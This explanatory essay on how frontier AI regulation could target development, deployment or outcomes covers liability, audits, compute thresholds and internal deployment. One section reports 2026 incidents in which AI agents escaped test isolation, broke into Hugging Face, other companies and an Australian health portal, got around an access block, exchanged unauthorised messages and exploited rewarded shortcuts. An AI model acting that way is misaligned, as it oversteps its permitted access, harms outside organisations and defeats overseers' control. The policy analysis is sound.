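# What regulation of advanced AI should target: development, deployment or outcomes

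## What does it mean for a rule to target a process, a deployment or an outcome?

Regulation of advanced AI consists of the statutes, agency rules and court-made duties that apply to the most capable AI systems and the companies that develop them. Debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Few companies train them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States and estimates that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

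A government can regulate AI development, meaning everything a company does to build a model, including training, testing and securing it. It can regulate deployment, which means putting the model into use. Or it can attach consequences to outcomes, the harms and benefits that a system produces. A single statute can pick out companies by their size, tell them how to test, and penalise them only after an accident, so people disagree about which kind of law it is.

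### From training run to effects

A frontier model begins with pre-training, in which a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, or "weights") learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across a body of text that includes nearly the whole internet. Pre-training uses so much computing power that outsiders can notice it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that because companies could improve their models only by buying more scarce chips and energy, regulators could track those purchases and see who was scaling up. Regulators could also predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be.

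Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human raters prefer and, more recently, reward it for solving hard problems in mathematics and code. When compute thresholds first appeared in policy, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per cent, and that many expected it to grow. Capability had also come to depend on letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers, a technique that OpenAI brought to market with its o1 model in September 2024.

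Developers test the model throughout this process. They measure its abilities, including unwanted ones, and "red-team" it, which means attacking their own system to find failures. A model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, and some may be indeterminate until training ends, or even afterwards.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses its own model inside the company, often well before any customer sees it. Engineers may have it write code, watch for intruders or help design its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that quietly uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A rule that starts to apply only when a model is released to people outside the company would miss all of these uses.

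A company can release a model through an app or a paid API, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them (an open-weight model). Other firms then combine the model with their own software and with other models, and their customers use the result in ways the developer may never have considered. Some users try to get the model to bypass its safeguards, and other people plant text on web pages to trick AI agents that read them. The effects of all this activity can include a repaired program, a fraud, a new drug candidate or an attack.

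The order is only approximate, since a company can retrain a model after release, and a model used inside the company can influence how the next one is developed. Some dangers fall outside the sequence. For example, a foreign government could steal an important algorithm that a developer had guarded badly and use it to train its own model. No rule about the developer's models, at any stage, would have addressed that failure.

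### Trigger, target, timing and enforcer

People arguing over whether to regulate "models" or "uses" tend to conflate four questions: what makes someone subject to a rule, what the rule constrains, when the law intervenes, and who enforces it.

The trigger is the feature that brings a model or company under a rule. It could be training compute or a company's annual spending. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), a summary of workshops with academics, civil society and industry, adds scores on capability tests, energy cost, and how deeply a model is integrated into society. The last would follow the pattern of Europe's rules for very large online platforms. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that, whatever the trigger, nobody can enforce a rule or comply with it without some way to tell whether a given product falls under it.

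A rule's target is what it constrains, which can be a practice, a release, a use or a result. The target can vary independently of the trigger, which is the condition that makes the rule apply. For example, a law that covers every company spending over a billion dollars a year on AI could require those companies to file a one-page registration, or it could forbid them to start a training run without permission.

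The law can intervene before the conduct (by requiring permission to train a model), after the conduct but before anyone is harmed (by fining a developer for skipping a required test), or after the harm (by awarding damages). The enforcer might be an agency with inspectors, a state attorney general, victims who sue, or an independent verification organization, which is a private body the government has approved to check developers' safety practices.

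An example shows how freely these parts combine. For the trigger, take the sample wording that Ball and Ramakrishnan offer: a company comes under the law if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. For the duty, borrow from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to submit safety plans setting out how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. For the penalty, borrow from the same bill and let the attorney general seek damages when a developer's failure to comply causes such a harm. The result has a developer-based trigger, a process duty and an outcome-based penalty. (SB 1047 itself had a model-based trigger, training compute above 10^26 operations, to which a later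 amendment added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. The combination here is purely an illustration.)

Each part of the rule can change independently. Adding a fine for failing to submit the plan would allow enforcement before any harm occurs, without changing which companies are covered or what they must do. Letting victims sue as well would change only who can enforce the rule. Replacing the plan with a duty to verify customers' identities would shift the target from development to deployment.

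An objection to a law's trigger is not necessarily an objection to the duties it imposes. For example, training compute may be a poor guide to danger. That is, on some evidence, a strong objection to using compute as a trigger, but it has no bearing on whether large developers should write safety plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for company-based coverage but leave open how strict the requirements should be. They also allow for hybrids in which a model's properties bring a company under the law and the duties then extend to everything risky the company does.

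### Planning, acting and output

Scholars classified rules by their targets long before frontier AI models existed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules target acting, for example by requiring a firm to install a particular filter or follow a particular procedure. Performance-based rules target output, for example by limiting emissions, and let the firm choose how to comply. Management-based rules target planning by requiring a firm to identify its own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct problems. All three types ultimately aim to change output, for example to achieve cleaner air or safer food.

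Their leading example is meat safety. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is of little use against microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to map their production, find the points where they could control hazards, set a limit for each point, and record how often they checked and what they did when a limit was not met. The firm chooses the limits and needs no advance approval. Inspectors may later read this plan and the records and take samples, and can find the firm in violation if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated meat leaves the plant.

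Performance-based rules work only when the government can measure an output, or a close proxy for it, at reasonable cost. Technology-based rules work only when firms are similar and their methods change little, since otherwise the regulator prescribes equipment that is wrong for some firms from the start and eventually wrong for all of them. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest where measurement is expensive and firms are diverse or fast-changing, because that is where firms know the most relative to the regulator. Chemical safety is an example, since counting disasters could not measure how safe any single plant is. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US workplace-safety agency eventually required firms to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process and to arrange compliance audits every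 three years.

The obvious worry is a plan that sits in a drawer. Coglianese and Lazer treat it formally. Let C be the cost of planning and M the net payoff to the firm from carrying out the plan, which it learns only once it has planned; E(M) is what it expects beforehand. Four cases follow:

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm regulates itself and needs no mandate.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, the government need only force the firm to plan, and self-interest does the rest. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals rests on this idea. It requires plans without requiring firms to follow them, and in one survey about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.
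- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly, dislikes what it finds and stops. Here a duty to implement is necessary, but imposed alone it gives firms a reason to avoid looking, or to hide what they saw.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the government has to compel both planning and implementation. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

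Much frontier safety work plausibly belongs in that last group. A test for dangerous abilities costs money, and acting on a bad result may delay a launch worth far more. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would also have reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one were what brought them under regulation.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the scheme to AI and conclude that management-based rules should be the principal approach. They argue that AI systems differ in design, data and purpose, and that the outputs of concern are too numerous and too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They say the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already takes much of this approach, since it requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, alongside more prescriptive elements such as a ban on government "social scoring". The evidence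 they cite that planning duties reduce harm comes from other fields: less toxic air pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules. This evidence is encouraging but may not carry over to AI, because food processors understand salmonella much better than anyone yet understands deception by AI models.

Coglianese and Crum's typology covers all of AI, from film recommendations to self-driving cars, but frontier developers are few and copy each other quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that basically all of them reproduced the o1 approach within months. Frontier developers may therefore be similar enough at any one moment for a technical rule to fit, though it would probably not fit a year later. Prescriptive rules look more practical where methods have settled. Toner and Fist judged protection against model theft the closest to ready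 of the stricter requirements they considered, because existing software-security standards carry over, whereas in 2023 developers had no agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities. The typology seems to give better answers for one risk at a time than for AI as a whole.

Regulators also have to choose how detailed a rule should be. A broad principle, such as "frontier systems should be safe and secure", can serve the same purpose as a specific rule, such as "evaluate every model with the following protocol". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and making the rules more specific as knowledge accumulates. They acknowledge that this advice depends on assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest.

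### Safety regulation or liability

A performance standard is an outcome rule that can apply before any harm occurs. For example, a factory that exceeds an emissions limit breaks the rule even if no one falls ill. Liability also targets outcomes, but it makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that affect whether society should control a risk through rules of conduct or the threat of a lawsuit.

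One consideration is who knows the risk. If the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, official rules will often require the wrong precautions, and it may be wiser to let those people choose the precautions and pay for any harm. This seems to favour liability for frontier AI, because according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have much better access to information and expertise than regulators, and some of what they know is hard to convey even under a duty to share it. But developers can know their product well without knowing its risks, and the same paper records significant disagreement among experts about the dangers. Liability also relies on what victims notice, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, and is weaker where it takes state effort to discover the harmful behaviour. Someone whose bank account has been emptied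 will notice, but when a model misleads its testers, there is not yet an injured person who could sue.

Another factor is whether the injurer can pay. A company that might cause more damage than it is worth has too little reason to be careful, since it can lose only what it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that large firms can be judgment-proof too. SB 1047's definition of critical harm started at $500 million and had no upper limit. Safety rules avoid this problem because a firm can comply with them whatever its assets.

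Developers may also escape being sued, because harm can be spread thinly over many people, emerge years later or be hard to trace. After a break-in, for example, investigators may be unable to tell which AI model helped the intruder, if any did. The more likely developers are to avoid court, the less liability deters them, and the stronger the case for rules that apply before harm occurs.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But individual cases are expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly puts victims' share at roughly half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the American compensation scheme for vaccine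 injuries. A frontier AI regulator would also be cheap to run compared with food or workplace safety regulators, because it would have only a handful of developers to supervise.

Shavell's general conclusion was that liability should mainly handle ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. The same frontier model could contribute to both kinds of harm. A customer who loses a week's sales to faulty AI-written code has something close to an ordinary claim, while an attack that shuts down a power grid is a hazard of the kind societies usually regulate. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither method is always better and that using them together is generally advantageous.

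### The instruments, and one invented case

Five instruments recur in the debate. An audit is a check, usually by outsiders, of whether a company's safety practices meet a standard and match what the company says about them. A licence is government permission that a company needs before training or releasing a model. Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under a negligence rule it applies only to those who were careless, while under strict liability it applies to anyone who caused the harm. Benefit-directed regulation uses rules or incentives to bring about good results from AI as well as to prevent harm.

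Suppose a frontier developer trains a general-purpose model called Model V. During testing, staff discover that it is very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let intruders in) and can sometimes write code to exploit them. The company's engineers use it on their own systems for two months, and then the company sells access online. A hospital software supplier uses Model V to find a serious flaw and releases a fix. A criminal group also finds the flaw with Model V and breaks into hospitals that have not yet installed the fix.

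| Instrument | Where it would meet Model V |
|---|---|
| Compute governance | Before pre-training, when the developer books a large cluster and the data-centre operator has to identify its customer |
| Duty to keep a safety framework (a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks) | During training and testing, when the developer has to look for such abilities and decide in advance what to do about them |
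| Audit | From testing through internal deployment, when an outsider checks that the company ran the tests it promised and controlled its engineers' access |
| Licence | Before training or before release, when an official can refuse permission or attach conditions |
| Rules on use | After release, when the law forbids the break-in and may oblige hospitals to install repairs promptly |
| Liability | After the break-in, when hospitals and patients seek damages from the developer, the software supplier or the criminals |
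| Benefit-directed regulation | Shortly before release, when public money or a legal duty gives the makers of hospital software early access to find and repair flaws |

Several of these rules depend on each other. An official cannot attach sensible conditions to an ability that nobody tested for, and early access for defenders depends on the developer knowing about the ability. If the hospitals sue for negligence, the court will probably want to see the safety framework and the auditor's report.

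## Why start before a model is released?

Compute rules, safety frameworks and audits would all apply to the hypothetical Model V before any customer used it. The best-known argument for acting that early is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to the paper, many AI rules then in force or proposed applied to the settings where models are used, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The paper argues that such rules are useful but likely to miss some of the most severe risks, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models spread quickly.

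### Unexpected abilities, weak safeguards and rapid spread

A developer can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as it adds computing power, data and parameters, but it is much harder to predict when the model will acquire a particular skill. Anderljung and colleagues point to language models that, as they grew, quite suddenly became able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Some researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, but even a dangerous skill that developed gradually could go unnoticed, because a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all.

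A model can also gain abilities after release, even if its developer doesn't change it. Customers can train it further on their own data, connect it to a search engine or other software, or find better ways to prompt it. For example, users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

Safeguards can also fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find ways around the training. Anderljung and colleagues regarded reliable control of a powerful model's behaviour as a largely unsolved technical problem. Unexpected abilities make this problem harder, since a developer can hardly design a safeguard against an ability it does not know the model has.

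Models also spread beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but vastly less to use, so far more people could afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Even without a leak, competitors commonly matched a newly announced result within one or two years. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical and that some of this copying is harmless or useful.

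The argument for checking a model before release depends on these problems in combination. If a developer could always withdraw a model, it could release it and watch for trouble, and it would mainly need good monitoring to deal with surprises or weak safeguards. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copied it, so the argument is strongest for those models. It is weaker for a model that customers reach through an API, because the developer can still add safeguards or cut off access, although it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

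Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should apply during development, at release and afterwards. At a minimum, they want developers to assess a model's dangerous abilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and repeat the assessment when new information appears. They apply these duties to models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because the assessment has to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them.

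Most of this argument concerns what a company should do before it gives others access to a model. It is a weaker argument for restricting what the company does with a model it keeps to itself, and those restrictions need separate reasons.

### Theft, internal deployment and automated research

One reason to regulate before release is the risk of theft. Anderljung and colleagues note that an adversary can steal a model before its developer deploys it, and that states and lone criminals have both stolen comparably valuable digital assets. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the monitoring and filters that a public service would have. A duty that begins at release would come too late to prevent such a theft.

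Another reason to start before release is internal deployment. A company's own engineers may have access to a more capable model than any customer does, with fewer restrictions. A blueprint for federal legislation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an American advocacy group, treats this as a central risk. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, there is already evidence that models in internal use can become dangerously capable before the public has any access to them.

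ARI singles out one internal use, automated AI research, in which models write the code, run the experiments and increasingly choose the next steps for building their successors. Faster research could speed up progress in every dangerous ability at once, so safety standards that a regulator reviews on a fixed cycle could fall behind. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, which makes reporting easier to set up early than late. People still disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle this have commercial reasons to keep it private.

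The figures that developers do publish show AI doing a rapidly growing share of their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

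All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. The figures are also hard to interpret. A company whose models write most of its code is not necessarily doing research five times as fast, since engineers may spend much of the saved time checking the results. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

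ARI would address the problem of self-reporting by asking developers for numbers that an auditor could check. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The reports would state, for example, what share of a developer's computing power runs autonomous research and what share of the output a person examines. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the models replaced, would only supplement these figures. The reports would also cover whether people can intervene before a model's output enters further research, and whether the output arrives too fast for anyone to assess it properly. Filing reports would not slow research by itself, and a truthful report alone would never bring a penalty. The scheme's value depends on whether a regulator could interpret the numbers and act on them in time.

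### Incidents during training and testing in 2026

Until 2026, much of this argument rested on prediction. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that some of their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, during work unrelated to serving customers.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main role, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and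 downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The behaviour had started much earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began leaving each other messages and finding unauthorised routes to the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios adds that OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded models for using unintended methods, which can reinforce that behaviour.

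OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack. Their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings, and the account of those weeks comes largely from the company.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they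 found as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models involved continued even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

Two more developers had similar accidents with the same testing firm. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and changed its internal systems after an error in the test set-up gave the model internet access. Google's model breached three companies. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* explains that the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real business. Google says the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real, and that it caused no damage.

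In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test, when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the agent as lacking the usual safeguards of a public model. It is less clear whether this happened in training or in evaluation, since BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* uses both words. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

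Meta confirmed its breach in early August, while still investigating it. More dates are public for the other cases.

| Case | Breach | Developer learned | Affected organisation learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July, after an alert the day before | By 16 July, through its own security team | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July, through its own review | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
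| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, through its own review | 11 September, a day after OpenAI emailed | 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July, from Irregular | Later, from Google | September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, which reports both statements. Some of the delay was on the Australian side, where nine days passed between OpenAI's email to an inbox for tips from the public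 and the prime minister's office hearing of the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had detected nothing, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Developers largely decided whether the public heard about these incidents. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not think its case warranted disclosure. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum, because it considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared. After Reuters exposed the incident, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define disclosure standards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations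 worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so the best-known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

### What a rule on release would have missed

A rule that applied only to releasing a model would probably not have covered any of these breaches. OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it adds for customers, which it believes would have blocked the behaviour. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, places the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches in internal evaluations rather than in customers' use. Google's case is less certain because the company has said only that the model was not its latest, so it may already have been on sale. Even if it was, a rule about what customers receive would not usually cover a contractor's test.

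A release rule could indirectly have made such accidents more likely. Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, and they turn safeguards off to measure its full ability. If the law made release depend on the results, developers would have reason to run more of them. Legislators who require testing therefore also need to think about how developers contain the tests.

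It is less obvious that a rule on development would have prevented the breaches. Anthropic already believed its test environment had no internet connection, so a duty only to isolate models would have added little. A duty to verify the isolation and monitor the tests as they ran might have helped, and Anthropic lists both among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Such a duty would also have to cover outside testing firms, since one of them, Irregular, took part in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests.

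Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the accidental openings at Anthropic and Meta with the OpenAI case, where an agent found its own way out. OpenAI had isolation and alarms, but its staff misjudged the warnings. A more useful rule in that case would specify who must be told of a warning and who has the authority to stop a test.

The developers also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend). OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Ordinary security standards for test environments might be enough if Anthropic's diagnosis holds generally, but if OpenAI's does, regulators would have to consider training itself,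 where the behaviour first appeared and some of the rewards encouraged it.

These breaches show that a model can harm outsiders before release. None caused a disaster, and they are weak evidence of how bad such harm could become. Laws against breaking into computers may apply before or after release, and the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated any. Liability law deals with who should pay for such incidents.

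### Objections to acting early

The simplest objection to starting before release is that most misuse requires access to the model. The criminals in the Model V example could do nothing with the model until its developer sold it to them, and the same is true of most fraudsters and propagandists. The danger from these people begins at release, so a government with few inspectors might reasonably assign them to that stage.

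This objection seems right about misuse by outsiders, apart from theft. But it does not cover accidents such as the breaches of 2026, which involved no malicious user. It also does not cover misuse by a developer's own staff, who have access from the start. The objection therefore supports using release rules for misuse by customers and development rules for theft, containment and internal use.

A more technical objection is that nobody can judge a model's risks well while it is still in training. Anderljung and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for this. Whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that the developer cannot see, since the same writing skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Users also find abilities and faults that developers missed, in one case years after release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,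 has said that some abilities are discovered only once a million people have the model. On this view, early assessments will overstate some risks and miss others, and a developer may learn more from a gradual release to small groups of users than from another month of testing.

But a developer can carry out many early duties without knowing how dangerous the model is, such as guarding its weights, checking that a test environment is sealed and recording what its agents do. Uncertainty is, if anything, a reason to take these steps. The objection is stronger against a rule requiring an official to approve a training run based on the model's predicted abilities. OpenAI's experience gives some support to both sides, because signs appeared in training two months before the attack, but the people who saw them did not understand what they meant.

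Early rules also burden research that may prove harmless. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, and OpenAI acknowledged that the controls it introduced after the July attack came at a cost to the speed of its research. British governments long preferred to regulate AI where people use it, partly for the sake of innovation. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, quote a 2022 policy paper to the effect that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". (Whether rules on use could be enough by themselves is a larger question.)

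The usual reply is to keep coverage narrow. ARI's blueprint would apply only to companies that have started or finished training a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds leave out almost all university research. Ritchie and colleagues, who want Britain to benefit from AI as well as limit its risks, recommend a flexible regulator that covers only the most advanced development.

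Narrow coverage does not help the companies that remain covered, which do much of the most important research. But these companies also pay for problems they find late. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its old records for incidents, with about 7,000 specialised chips assigned to the work. Much of that money might have been better spent on monitoring the agents while they were running.

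### How far the law reaches internal deployment

The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a product reaches the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it probably does not describe a model that escapes from a test by accident. An explanatory recital also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

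The exclusion is narrower than it sounds for a model that a company plans to sell. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", and it may learn this before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks across the model's whole life cycle. The clearest gap is for a powerful model that the company never intends to market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

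California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but it adds separate duties for internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. It must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

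SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to think about a model like the one involved in July. It would not necessarily have required much more, because developers write their own frameworks and the statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. All the known breaches of 2026 fall well below that threshold. The incidents that developers must report to the state mostly involve injury or harm on the same scale. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents leaving each other unauthorised messages would qualify.

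ARI's blueprint would remove the distinction between internal and external use by defining "deployment" to include both. Its duties would apply to a covered model regardless of who uses it or where. This would plausibly cover an evaluation inside the company, an engineer's use of a coding assistant and a test by a contractor such as Irregular. Federal standards, rather than the developer's own judgement, would determine whether the safeguards were adequate. The content of those standards matters more under such a broad definition, because a requirement that is easy to meet once, before a public launch, could be very burdensome if it applied to every internal experiment.

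## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A law on frontier AI needs a test that companies can use to determine whether it applies to them. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean either every model above a fixed level of risk or the most advanced models at a given moment, which change every few months. Under the first definition, the law applies to more models each year, including many that are far behind the newest ones. Under the second, a model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could drop out of the law by 2029 because better models exist, even though it would be no safer. Toner and Fist preferred the second definition because they thought regulation should begin by helping governments see what the newest models can do.

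Legislators can decide which models and companies a law covers based on training compute, a model's measured capability, a company's spending or revenue, or the company as a whole. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise them to start from the law's purpose. A law that aims to spare start-ups could exempt companies with few employees, while a law against AI-assisted hacking could use tests of hacking ability. Legislators should also ask how early anyone can measure the quantity, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can confirm the result. If companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies, they may all decide that it does not, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning.

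### Counting operations

Training compute does fairly well by these standards. A developer can estimate it before training begins, methods for measuring it exist, and the operators of large data centres may be able to check it. (Their role in enforcement belongs with compute governance.) A common estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or word-fragment), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from how training works. To predict a token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. N includes only "active" parameters because some models use a small subset of their parameters at a time.

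Suppose that Model V, the invented model from earlier, has 10^12 active parameters and trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. That is about the number of tokens that leading models seemed to use in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Then

C = 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Model V's training took nine times that much, which is 10 per cent below the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

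The margin is so small that whether Model V crosses the American line can depend on how its compute is counted. The calculation above includes only pre-training. If post-training makes up 15 per cent of the total, that total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the line. The model would also cross it, even without post-training, if the developer had another model of the same size write 10^13 of the training tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this would add 2 × 10^25 and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

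The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts the computing power used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer toward its 10^26 threshold. The definition does not mention the computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several other counting problems. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a rule has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A developer may spend heavily on an experimental technique that doesn't improve the model. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, all of their running time might count as training. A model above the threshold might help its developer discover a much more efficient design, which the developer could use to train a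 powerful successor below the threshold.

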